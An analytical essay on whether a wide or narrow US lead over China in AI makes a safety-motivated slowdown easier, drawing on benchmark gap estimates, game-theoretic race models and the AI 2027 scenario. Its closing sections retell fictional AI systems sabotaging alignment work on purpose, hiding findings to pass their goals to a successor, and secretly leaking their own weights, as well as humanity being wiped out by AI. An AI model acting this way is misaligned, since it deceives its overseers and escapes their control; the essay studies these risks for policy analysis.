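# Whether a wide or a narrow US lead in AI makes a safety-motivated slowdown easier

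## What an AI lead is and how it could pay for a slowdown

American and Chinese companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the American companies are ahead. A country with a lead could slow development for a while and still be ahead afterwards. This would give researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, which they cannot yet guarantee for very capable systems. It would also give them time to learn what harm a new system could do if someone misused it. People who write about AI policy disagree on how large the lead would have to be, and some doubt that a large lead helps at all.

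A lead is the number of months the country or company in second place (the follower) would need, at its present pace, to match what the leader can do now. A wide lead is roughly a year or more, and a narrow lead is roughly six months or less. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time.

A safety-motivated slowdown is a deliberate cut in the pace of capability gains, up to a full pause, to allow more time for safety work. This goes further than much AI safety policy. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, pointed out that a government can help companies report incidents, or clarify their liability for harm, without slowing anyone down. Strong regulation of large training runs, the computations that produce a new model, would slow American companies in particular. Stein-Perlman described this effect as "spending US lead time".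 A leader spends its lead when it slows down and the follower does not, because it gains time for safety work while its lead shrinks. If both slow down equally, the lead does not shrink.

### The case for a wide lead and the case against it

The argument for a wide lead is that the leader can slow down and stay ahead. A country eighteen months ahead can spend six months on testing and still be well in front, but a country three months ahead would lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the US has about ten times China's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and converts this into a lead of one to two years. It says the safety rules under discussion might add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. If American companies could train a model ten times the size of China's best without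 the rules, they could still train one about 9.8 times the size with them. The essay concedes that much stricter rules could matter if they arrived just as China solved its chip shortage and the US lost its "breathing room". Stein-Perlman was more cautious but reasoned in the same way. He guessed that the US should avoid slowing its leading companies by much, but listed evidence that foreign companies were further behind than he believed among the things that would change his mind.

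Opponents doubt that a country far ahead would use its lead this way. It may become complacent about both safety and its rival. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described US AI leaders and policymakers who "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, until a Chinese release in July 2026 unsettled them. A wide lead may also frighten the follower into a greater effort. Astral Codex Ten reports, but rejects as too clever, a version of this argument in which making its own advanced chips is something like China's fifth national priority, and too large an American lead could move it up to first. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that American chip restrictions had already provoked a similar reaction. If these opponents are right, a small lead makes restraint easier, because neither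 side can expect to win outright and both could gain from slowing together. Supporters of a wide lead reply that a small one produces racing, because the leader fears being overtaken during any month it spends on testing. Stein-Perlman asked whether the US would repeal its own safety rules once it saw its lead shrinking.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Suppose that both sides start at the same normal pace, which counts as 1, with the leader L months ahead. The leader then slows to a fraction f of the normal pace, and the follower moves at pace r. In each calendar month the follower makes r months' worth of normal progress and the leader makes f, so the gap closes by r − f. As long as r is larger than f, the lead is gone after

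T = L / (r − f) months.

During that time the leader advances by only fT months' worth of normal progress. The slowdown has therefore delayed its arrival at that level by

G = T − fT = L(1 − f) / (r − f) months,

and G is the extra time available for safety work. The table works this out for a lead of six months.

| Follower's pace (r) | Leader's pace (f) | Months until the lead is gone | Months gained |
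|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (half speed) | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 (pause) | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 (half speed) | 24 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0 (pause) | 8 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 (half speed) | 8 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 0 (pause) | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If the follower keeps to its normal pace, a leader that is six months ahead loses its lead after twelve months at half speed, or after six months if it pauses. Either way, it gains six months in total. The gain equals the lead for any f, because the two brackets cancel when r = 1, leaving G = L.

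The follower's reaction changes the result more than the leader's choice of speed does. Part of a follower's progress may come from copying the leader, for example through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) or theft. If so, a slower leader gives it less to copy. If the follower's pace falls to 0.75, a half-speed leader stays ahead for 24 months and gains 12, twice as many as before. In that row of the table, a pause gains less than half speed does, but a pause would probably slow the follower further by leaving it nothing new to copy. How far r would fall is uncertain. Chan testified that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese companies. In the last two rows, an alarmed follower instead speeds up by a quarter, and the gain shrinks from 6 months to 4 or 5.

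These calculations allow the leader to use up its whole lead. A government that wanted to keep three months of it could use only the other three. It would also have to choose when to use them, because it can use them only once. Stein-Perlman listed this as an opportunity cost, because strong rules that came into force later, when more dangerous systems were near, might be a better use of the same lead. The formula also treats the US as a single competitor, although several American companies are racing one another.

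### How large the lead is in late 2026

Nobody can observe L directly. Analysts estimate it by giving American and Chinese models the same tests, known as benchmarks, and finding how long ago the best American model matched the best Chinese model's current score. Most of the leading Chinese models in these comparisons are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through services run by the developer or its partners.

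The most recent figure is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that scores AI models. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days before December 3, 2026. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time that has passed since. On this method, the gap grows by a day every day until the next strong release, then drops suddenly. The gap at launch has also varied widely. It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

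In cybersecurity the gap is about twice as long. An October 16, 2026 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of hacking and defense skills. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end came from 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, according to Clark (2026) in the newsletter *Import AI 465*. On those tests, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 came closest to a closed model only 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer on long, many-step attacks.

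The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most explicit method. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Model i has an unknown ability θᵢ, question j has an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, plots each model's ability against its release date, and compares the American and Chinese trends. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July 8, doesn't give a lag in months, but release dates imply one. GLM-5.2 came out in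 June 2026 and performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of roughly six months. In cyber skills it matched a model from February, roughly four months older.

That assessment predates Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, examined Kimi K3 later in July, but they tested only its cybersecurity capabilities and did not estimate the US lead in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

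Public measurements from the second half of 2026 put the US lead at about three to seven months, which is narrow or just above the narrow range. If the follower kept its pace, using up the whole lead would allow about three to seven months of delay. Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, gave a similar estimate in a letter to the Commerce Department, describing Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind". The lead may soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that tighter chip rules and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, which would still not be a wide lead.

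### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of benchmark. Companies tend to publish results from tests they do well on, and public tests are easier to prepare for than private ones. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on the set CAISI had committed to in advance, some of which is not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across many models, with open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. This is a reason to treat three months as a low estimate.

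Composite indexes do not remove the problem, because someone has to decide what goes into them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, used two of them to measure how far Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier in July 2026. It was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which leans toward agent tasks and short programming problems, and about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks and adjusts for how hard each one is. A single number for the gap also averages over large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 led every American model at building attractive web pages but trailed a seven-month-old one on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

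The same analyst distinguishes two ways to measure a lead, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to use a lead to slow down. Nearly all published figures measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is today. A lead as defined above is the time the follower still needs to catch up. The two measures agree only if both sides advance at the same speed. On the ECI, Chinese models were improving more slowly. The backward-looking gap was about six months, but scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest American model then known, only in March 2027, eleven months after its release and a little under eight months after the forecast. Such forecasts are unreliable. On Raschka's index, Moonshot had overtaken Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated about level with Mythos Preview, by early November. That index differs from the ECI and rates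 Chinese models more favorably, but early November is still four months before the forecast date.

Comparing open models with closed ones also distorts estimates of the US lead, because openness and nationality are separate. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3 by Raschka's count, about three months behind the leading Chinese model. The gap between open and closed models approximates the US–China gap only while China's strongest models are open. Even then, dating a model by the release of its weights can overstate the gap. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes using the model through Moonshot's own service on October 23, twelve days before the weights were released. Counting from that day, China was 52 days behind on Raschka's index.

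American models that nobody outside the company can use can make the true US lead larger than the public one. Public measurements date a model from its release, but Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models that summer because the legal position on releasing them was unclear, and thought that more thorough safety testing might add another month to the true gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) likewise reported that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed on. Delaying a release shrinks the public gap even if internal development doesn't slow. Anyone watching only the public figures could therefore conclude that the US was using up its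 lead when it was not, and could also underestimate how much lead it had available to use. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would narrow the true gap.

### Months against capability

A lead in months measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability for a given lead. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a study that used 291 hacking tasks to rate models by the length of task they could handle, in hours of human work. Since 2019 that length had doubled every 9.8 months on average, but since 2024 it had doubled every 5.7 months. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. At the older rate, a 5.7-month lag meant that the leader could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long (2 to the power 5.7/9.8), while at the newer rate it means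 tasks twice as long. In software engineering, where scaling01 gives a doubling time of about four months, a six-month lead comes to a factor of 2.8.

A lead of a few months can still be a large gap in practice. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In the May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about fourteen times as high. On a task that the Chinese model would solve half the time, the American one would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

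A lead can also grow at different rates in months and in capability without a dramatic acceleration in progress. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points on the ECI, roughly the step from OpenAI's o3 to its GPT-5. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, a third longer, but the gap in points at 8, only a seventh larger.

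Faster AI progress can shorten or lengthen the time a leading country could pause before being caught. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and progress then doubles in speed for both sides. The gap in capability is the same, but the follower could now close it in three months. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need twice the capability gap. It might achieve that if it were first to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, because its own progress would speed up before the follower's did. But it would also give up far more progress for each month it paused.

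## The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The calculation for using up a lead took the follower's pace as given. In a real race, the follower chooses its pace based on how near it is to winning and how much it would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that choice, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Several later models give the same result, but in others a close race is safer.

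### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

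A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

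### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by undercutting only if

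s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible, because s is also its chance of winning safely. But if s were above Δ/e, the follower would undercut it. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e.

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula as a special case of a broader model and add that the follower chooses (1 − e) times the leader's safety. When Δ is below e, this choice gives the follower the same score as the leader, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

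With e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses 0.6, and one ahead by 0.5 chooses complete safety. Suppose the leader ahead by 0.1 started at 0.6 instead. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of just under 0.5, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. The leader would then reduce its own safety to get back in front, and the cuts would continue until it reached 0.2, where the follower gets 0.1 whether it undercuts the leader or not.

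The table gives the leader's safety at other levels of enmity.

| Enmity (e) | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, until safety is complete. At e = 0.1, even the narrowest lead in the table is enough for the leader to take full precautions. A policy that widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 would leave the leader's safety unchanged at 0.4.

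In this model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so Δ measures the lead as a share of the progress a team would give up for complete safety, not in months. If complete safety would delay a team by twelve months, a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.5. At e = 1, the leader could then spend six months on precautions without falling behind, as in the earlier arithmetic for a follower that keeps its normal pace. At e = 0.5, it could spend all twelve, because the follower would also spend six months on precautions.

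Whether a lead is wide enough therefore depends on how long complete safety would take. With enmity of 0.5 and the US lead of three to seven months measured in late 2026, the leader's safety would be between 0.5 and 1 if complete safety took a year, and between 0.25 and about 0.6 if it took two. Nobody knows the time required or the enmity well enough to choose between these ranges.

A narrow race is also bad for the team that wins it. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2. If the leader could bind itself to complete safety before the follower chose, the follower would win with safety just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to about 10 percent. The leader would do better by losing, because its expected payoff would be half of 0.9, or 0.45. But the promise is not credible without some means of enforcing it, because once the follower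 had settled on 0.9, the leader could reduce its own precautions slightly and win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements to move the teams away from the equilibrium when the race is especially dangerous.

### Secrecy and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill decides the race more than corner-cutting does. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

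| µ | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, it is always safest for teams to know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', since a team that may already be ahead has less reason to gamble. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will also cut corners on safety if it sees a rival close behind. Public capabilities are therefore more dangerous than secret ones when skill matters a lot and enmity is high, and safer when both are low.

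Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With µ and e both at 1 and capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent. The exception is a race with secret capabilities and a high µ, where having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share of it goes to speed.

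Δ is the gap between the top team and the second team, whichever country the second team is in. If the second team is another American company, the US could be two years ahead of China while its leading company has almost no room to slow down. American companies could use the national lead to slow down only if the government slowed them all together, or if enmity among them were much lower than between the two countries.

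### When luck can decide the winner

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in precautions can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this. With k standing for capability minus safety, team i beats team j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a better score brings victory. A team ahead by 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 2 and 88 percent of the time at m = 20.

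At low decisiveness, cutting corners gains a team little, so even evenly matched teams keep most of their precautions. At high decisiveness, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues, and a race between teams that know they are evenly matched becomes the most dangerous kind. The effect of information also depends on decisiveness (m). In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one.

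Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise once researchers know what remains to be done. If they are right, a lead of a few months is less worrying while nobody knows how to build very powerful AI than it would be near the end of development.

### When a distant follower gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions under which a close race is safer. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, moving through three levels of knowledge, and at the third level the technology is safe. In each period a state can wait, deploy the strongest version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment may win the race, cause a shared disaster or fail.

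A state at level 1 that wants to compete has only one version of the technology available, a risky one. In one of their examples, deploying it carries an 11 percent chance of disaster. A state at level 2 understands the technology better, so it can deploy a version of the same strength with a 1 percent chance of disaster. Catching up thus gives a reckless follower a safer way to compete.

In a single-turn version of the choice, the follower will certainly lose if it waits, and losing is e times as bad for it as a disaster. If it deploys, the race ends at once with probability q, which includes a probability d of disaster. The follower therefore does better to deploy if e × q is greater than d. If d is 0.11, it deploys when e = 0.6 and q = 0.5, which give a product of 0.3, but waits when e = 0.3 and q = 0.2, which give 0.06.

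In the full model, the danger is greatest when a hostile follower is behind but still has a real chance of winning. If the follower is too far behind to have that chance, or is only moderately hostile, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the least risky equilibrium in each case, so the risk between real states might be higher.

Stafford and colleagues reach a different result from Armstrong and colleagues because of one assumption. In the 2013 model, a follower that trails by more than the leader's whole safety margin cannot win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower with inferior technology always has some chance of winning. A wide American lead would be reassuring if a less advanced Chinese system could not change the outcome, but much less so if that system could still be decisive in, say, a cyberattack. Stafford and colleagues warn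 against treating their result as a reason to help a follower catch up. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk, whereas a change in the gap can raise or lower it.

The size of the gap also affects whether the two sides can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which a follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for coming first is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

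### When the leader can pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing and pausing on the way to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI. The harm from that outcome, C, can exceed the value of winning, which they set at 1. They assume that a rival's victory may be worth nothing to the loser, and that the better-placed state usually wins.

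Under Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formulas, a race is the only stable outcome for two equal states if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states might both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other. If C is above 8.9, both pause.

With a gap of 0.3, twice the handicap that a pause imposes, the leader pauses at any value of C, even if the follower races. The follower joins it only if C is above about 3.9. When C is between 3.9 and 8.9, the wide lead therefore makes a joint pause easier, because the pause no longer depends on trust. A narrow lead is more favorable to a joint pause when C is between 1.6 and 3.9, since evenly matched rivals might pause together but a distant follower races even when the leader pauses.

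The leader loses little by pausing in this model because a pause is only a fixed handicap. With a gap of 0.3, a leader that pauses while the follower races still wins about 82 percent of the time. A leader that stopped altogether would eventually be overtaken.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed continuously and react to each other. The top speed of development is 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China.

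What happens depends on the hazard of racing:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the two sides race, and no lasting joint restraint from a level start is stable in their main analysis.
- If it is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
- If it is higher still, racing at all times is no longer stable.

In the restrained equilibrium, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research slows down and lets the follower catch up. Both then advance no faster than safety research does. The leader gives up its whole lead because it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level. In one example in the middle range, a leader facing a rival that never stops racing earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing immediately, a small difference but enough to make it race.

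Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy. A company that can hide a new model before deploying it can abandon joint restraint and build a lead before its rival reacts. If it can hide the model for long enough, restraint in the middle range collapses. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. When teams can respond to one another, they can also use it to punish cheating.

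### How long the lead lasts, and whether the race ends

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, restates these choices in months. The follower gets some of its ideas from the leader, so it slows down as it closes in on a leader that has stopped. In Gan's main example, a leader six months ahead could pause for twelve months before the follower caught up, so the follower would average half its normal pace. Gan takes the twelve months from a published scenario as an input, so the figure is not a finding. For it to hold, the leader's ideas would have to supply about 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

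A follower with as much computing power as the leader, and no need to copy, would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. Two leads of equal length can therefore allow pauses of very different lengths. Gan's results on agreements also support the wide-lead side. A follower that can catch up in 4.4 months leaves less time to respond if it secretly breaks a joint pause, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the monitoring cost in Gan's example, the two sides could sustain an agreement for almost 19 months if the follower depended on copying, but could not begin one if it had equal computing power. Halving that cost would let them begin an agreement in the equal-power case.

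The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan tested a rule that caps the monthly risk from the leader's own AI. The rule cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when the leader had no rival, but raised it from 80 to 97 percent when a follower was racing it. In the race, the rule slowed the leader late, when the follower could catch up by building very capable systems of its own.

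All the percentages in Gan's model are illustrative, and they depend heavily on an assumption that Armstrong and colleagues also make, that the race ends when somebody wins. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent if the first side to finish can remove the danger from both programs, but it is 79 percent if the other side keeps going until it finishes too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a related effect, in which both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Using a lead to make American systems safe therefore helps much less if a less careful program completes its own system a year later.

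### What the models take for granted

The formula Δ/e assumes that both sides know the gap. Published estimates of the US lead differ by several months, and errors in either direction are harmful. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 but believes it is ahead by 0.1 will choose safety of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.6 and still won. If it is ahead by 0.1 but believes it is ahead by 0.3, it will choose 0.6, and a follower that knows the true gap will choose less safety and win.

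The model also assumes that all safety work slows a team down. A reader on LessWrong, in the thread *AI arms race*, objected that a system may need to be safe in some respects to work well at all. If so, some safety work does not slow the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that researchers use today's AI systems to do safety research. If development runs twice as fast, they have half as long to use each generation of systems for that work. Racing then slows the growth of safety knowledge, as well as giving teams a reason to skip precautions they already know how to take.

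Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues give an example with low enmity in which the strongest version of a technology is so dangerous that neither state deploys it. If its risk of disaster falls from just over 20 percent to just under 17 percent, both states deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk rises. A slowdown that made advanced AI only somewhat safer could have the same effect.

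Finally, the leader in the 2013 model wants safety for selfish reasons. It knows the odds of disaster and would suffer the full loss, so it takes every precaution it can without falling behind. Real leaders may think the danger is small, or may care more about the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that in a large enough market, companies race even when reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Δ/e is therefore best read as the most safety a leader could choose without losing the race, and a complacent leader with a wide gap could choose much less.

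## AI 2027: one lead, two endings

The race models assume that a leader knows how dangerous its AI is. A real leader may have only ambiguous test results, and its staff may disagree about them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast built around such a case. An American company two months ahead of its Chinese rival finds signs that its best AI is working against the company. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps going.

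### From six months to two

*AI 2027* calls the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese one DeepCent. In its scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, and China has only 12 percent of the world's AI compute, partly because of export controls on advanced chip sales. The six-month figure, written in April 2025, turned out to be close. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months in June 2026. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 implied a lead of about six months.

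OpenBrain then starts to automate its own research. AI 2027 tracks this with a multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than with human researchers alone. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027, when OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, but in February Chinese intelligence steals its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy about 4 percent of the weights from each of roughly 25 servers. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

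By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its multiplier is 10, which OpenBrain reached in June. OpenBrain's multiplier has since risen to 25. If it rose steadily, OpenBrain made about 35 months' worth of unassisted progress in those two months, which would take DeepCent about three and a half months at its present pace. The lead is narrow whether it is counted as two months or three and a half, but the gap in capability is large. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

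The theft gave DeepCent a model but no chips. In August China has 10 percent of the world's compute, against 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies. DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. The gap therefore starts to grow again and reaches three months by November if OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

### How theft limits what a lead is worth

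A wide lead gives the follower a stronger reason to steal the leader's newest model, because stealing it skips the work of building it, however far behind the follower was. A single theft could erase most of a one-year lead, which is much more than a follower could gain if it were only two months behind.

After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centers, so another theft of the same kind would take more than three months, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*. With that delay, a follower two months behind would gain little from stealing a model, while one a year behind would still gain about nine months.

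A slowdown makes the leader more exposed to theft. A stolen model soon goes out of date while the leader keeps improving its AI, but during a pause the leader's best model stays current and thieves have longer to reach it. Strong security would reduce the danger, but it takes time to build. Dean (2025) estimated in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that a company able to stop criminal gangs would need about a year to become able to stop the most capable states, even if the government made the work a top priority. A country that began this work only when it wanted to slow down would be too late. Ideas are even harder to protect, because employees can carry them in their heads. In the scenario, one remaining spy tells China about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before being exposed in August, when the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped.

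In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026), a variant of the original scenario by the same research group, AI Futures Project, the US loses its lead through theft just as it acts on safety. China starts more than six months behind. In October 2027 Agent-4, which helps to run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, secretly lets Chinese hackers copy its weights. The US president then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because tests suggest that it is misaligned. But DeepCent has already used the stolen copy to improve its own AI, and by early November the US is behind China for the first time.

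Real officials worry about theft too. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood put China about seven months behind the US and described an "escalating campaign to steal and subvert American AI".

### A committee splits six to four

In the original scenario, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and is better than any human at AI research. In tests, adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which would make sense if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. The probes are prone to false alarms, so this is not proof. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. The company's leaders are interested, but they fear that a pause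 would give China the lead.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Opponents of a slowdown tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that the US would lose its lead by slowing down unless it sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and that both are unlikely. The story then splits into two endings.

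| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| US lead afterwards | 3 months in November 2027 | None in December 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| US–China deal | 2029, a sham that serves the two sides' AIs | July 2028, once the US is ahead again |
| Outcome | AI wipes out humanity in 2030 | People stay in control, though perhaps only a small group of them |

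AI 2027 attributes the committee's slowdown vote to public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment. The US lead is two months in both endings, so its size cannot explain the difference between them.

In October, the short lead is the main argument against slowing down. In the race ending, the lead grows, and this soon becomes an argument against slowing down too. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, who has seen evidence of misalignment himself, offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. Opponents of a wide lead expect this kind of complacency, and here it sets in with a lead of only three months.

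### What the slowdown costs and what it buys

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold. They question copies of Agent-4 that cannot communicate with one another, and the copies give conflicting answers. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has been hiding what it learned about the inner workings of AI models so that it could give its successor its own goals. OpenBrain shuts it down.

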